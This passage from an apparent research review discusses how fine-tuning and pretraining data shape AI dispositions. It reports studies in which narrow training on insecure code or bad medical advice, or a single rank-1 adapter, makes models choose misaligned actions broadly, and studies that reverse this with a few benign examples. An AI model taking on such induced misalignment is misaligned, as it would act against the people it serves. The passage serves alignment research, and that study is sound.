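The symmetry with emergent misalignment is still incomplete. The health conversations were narrow in subject but designed to reward general traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, whereas insecure code shows only one kind of bad conduct. The health-trained model gained only 3.7 points on the evaluation of general misalignment, which is the closest match to the original effect, and that gain could have been chance. Neither study tested a rank-1 adapter on good examples, so the rank-1 experiments on bad advice have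 no direct counterpart yet.

### Dispositions from pretraining

If later training selects from what pretraining supplied, changing the pretraining data should change the dispositions available. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they read about AI. The evaluation asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action:

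| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, topics covered by added documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

These are base models, so the differences existed before any assistant training. Tice and colleagues then gave all four the same SFT and DPO, including 26,000 preference pairs about safety, but a difference remained. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining data included text about aligned AI.

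The results are mixed. After SFT and DPO, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because a clearer representation of bad conduct makes it easier to train a model away from it. The tests were simple two-way choices, and each model was pretrained only once.

It is also unclear how long such dispositions last in other settings. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that train models on documents about values between pretraining and assistant training. In some, the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

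### Easy to select, easy to replace

These experiments favour the targeting reading on breadth, because a rank-1 update can affect behaviour far beyond the subject it was trained on. It apparently does this by strengthening or weakening something general that the model already represents. Most of the evidence comes from SFT or from reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, so it shows what small updates can do rather than what human preference training usually does. A low-rank preference update might still select only a polite tone.

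The same experiments give some support to the view that alignment is shallow, in the sense that it is easily undone. Turner and colleagues started with fully trained assistants, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to change how they answered ordinary questions. The new misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, and even examples unrelated to alignment could work.

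Rao and colleagues at first saw a faster recovery. About 40 good examples realigned their model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model no longer resisted the second round of bad advice. Some apparent changes in disposition may therefore depend on superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

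Giving a model a better disposition does not necessarily prevent later training from replacing it. Tice and colleagues found that adding text about aligned AI to pretraining did not protect their models against emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning on beneficial conduct in many subjects. When they later trained that model to give bad medical advice, its score on a main health benchmark fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison model's 0.35. But its score on general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36, so it learned most of the harmful behavior but generalized it much less. However, the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so extensive reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards might have given the same protection.
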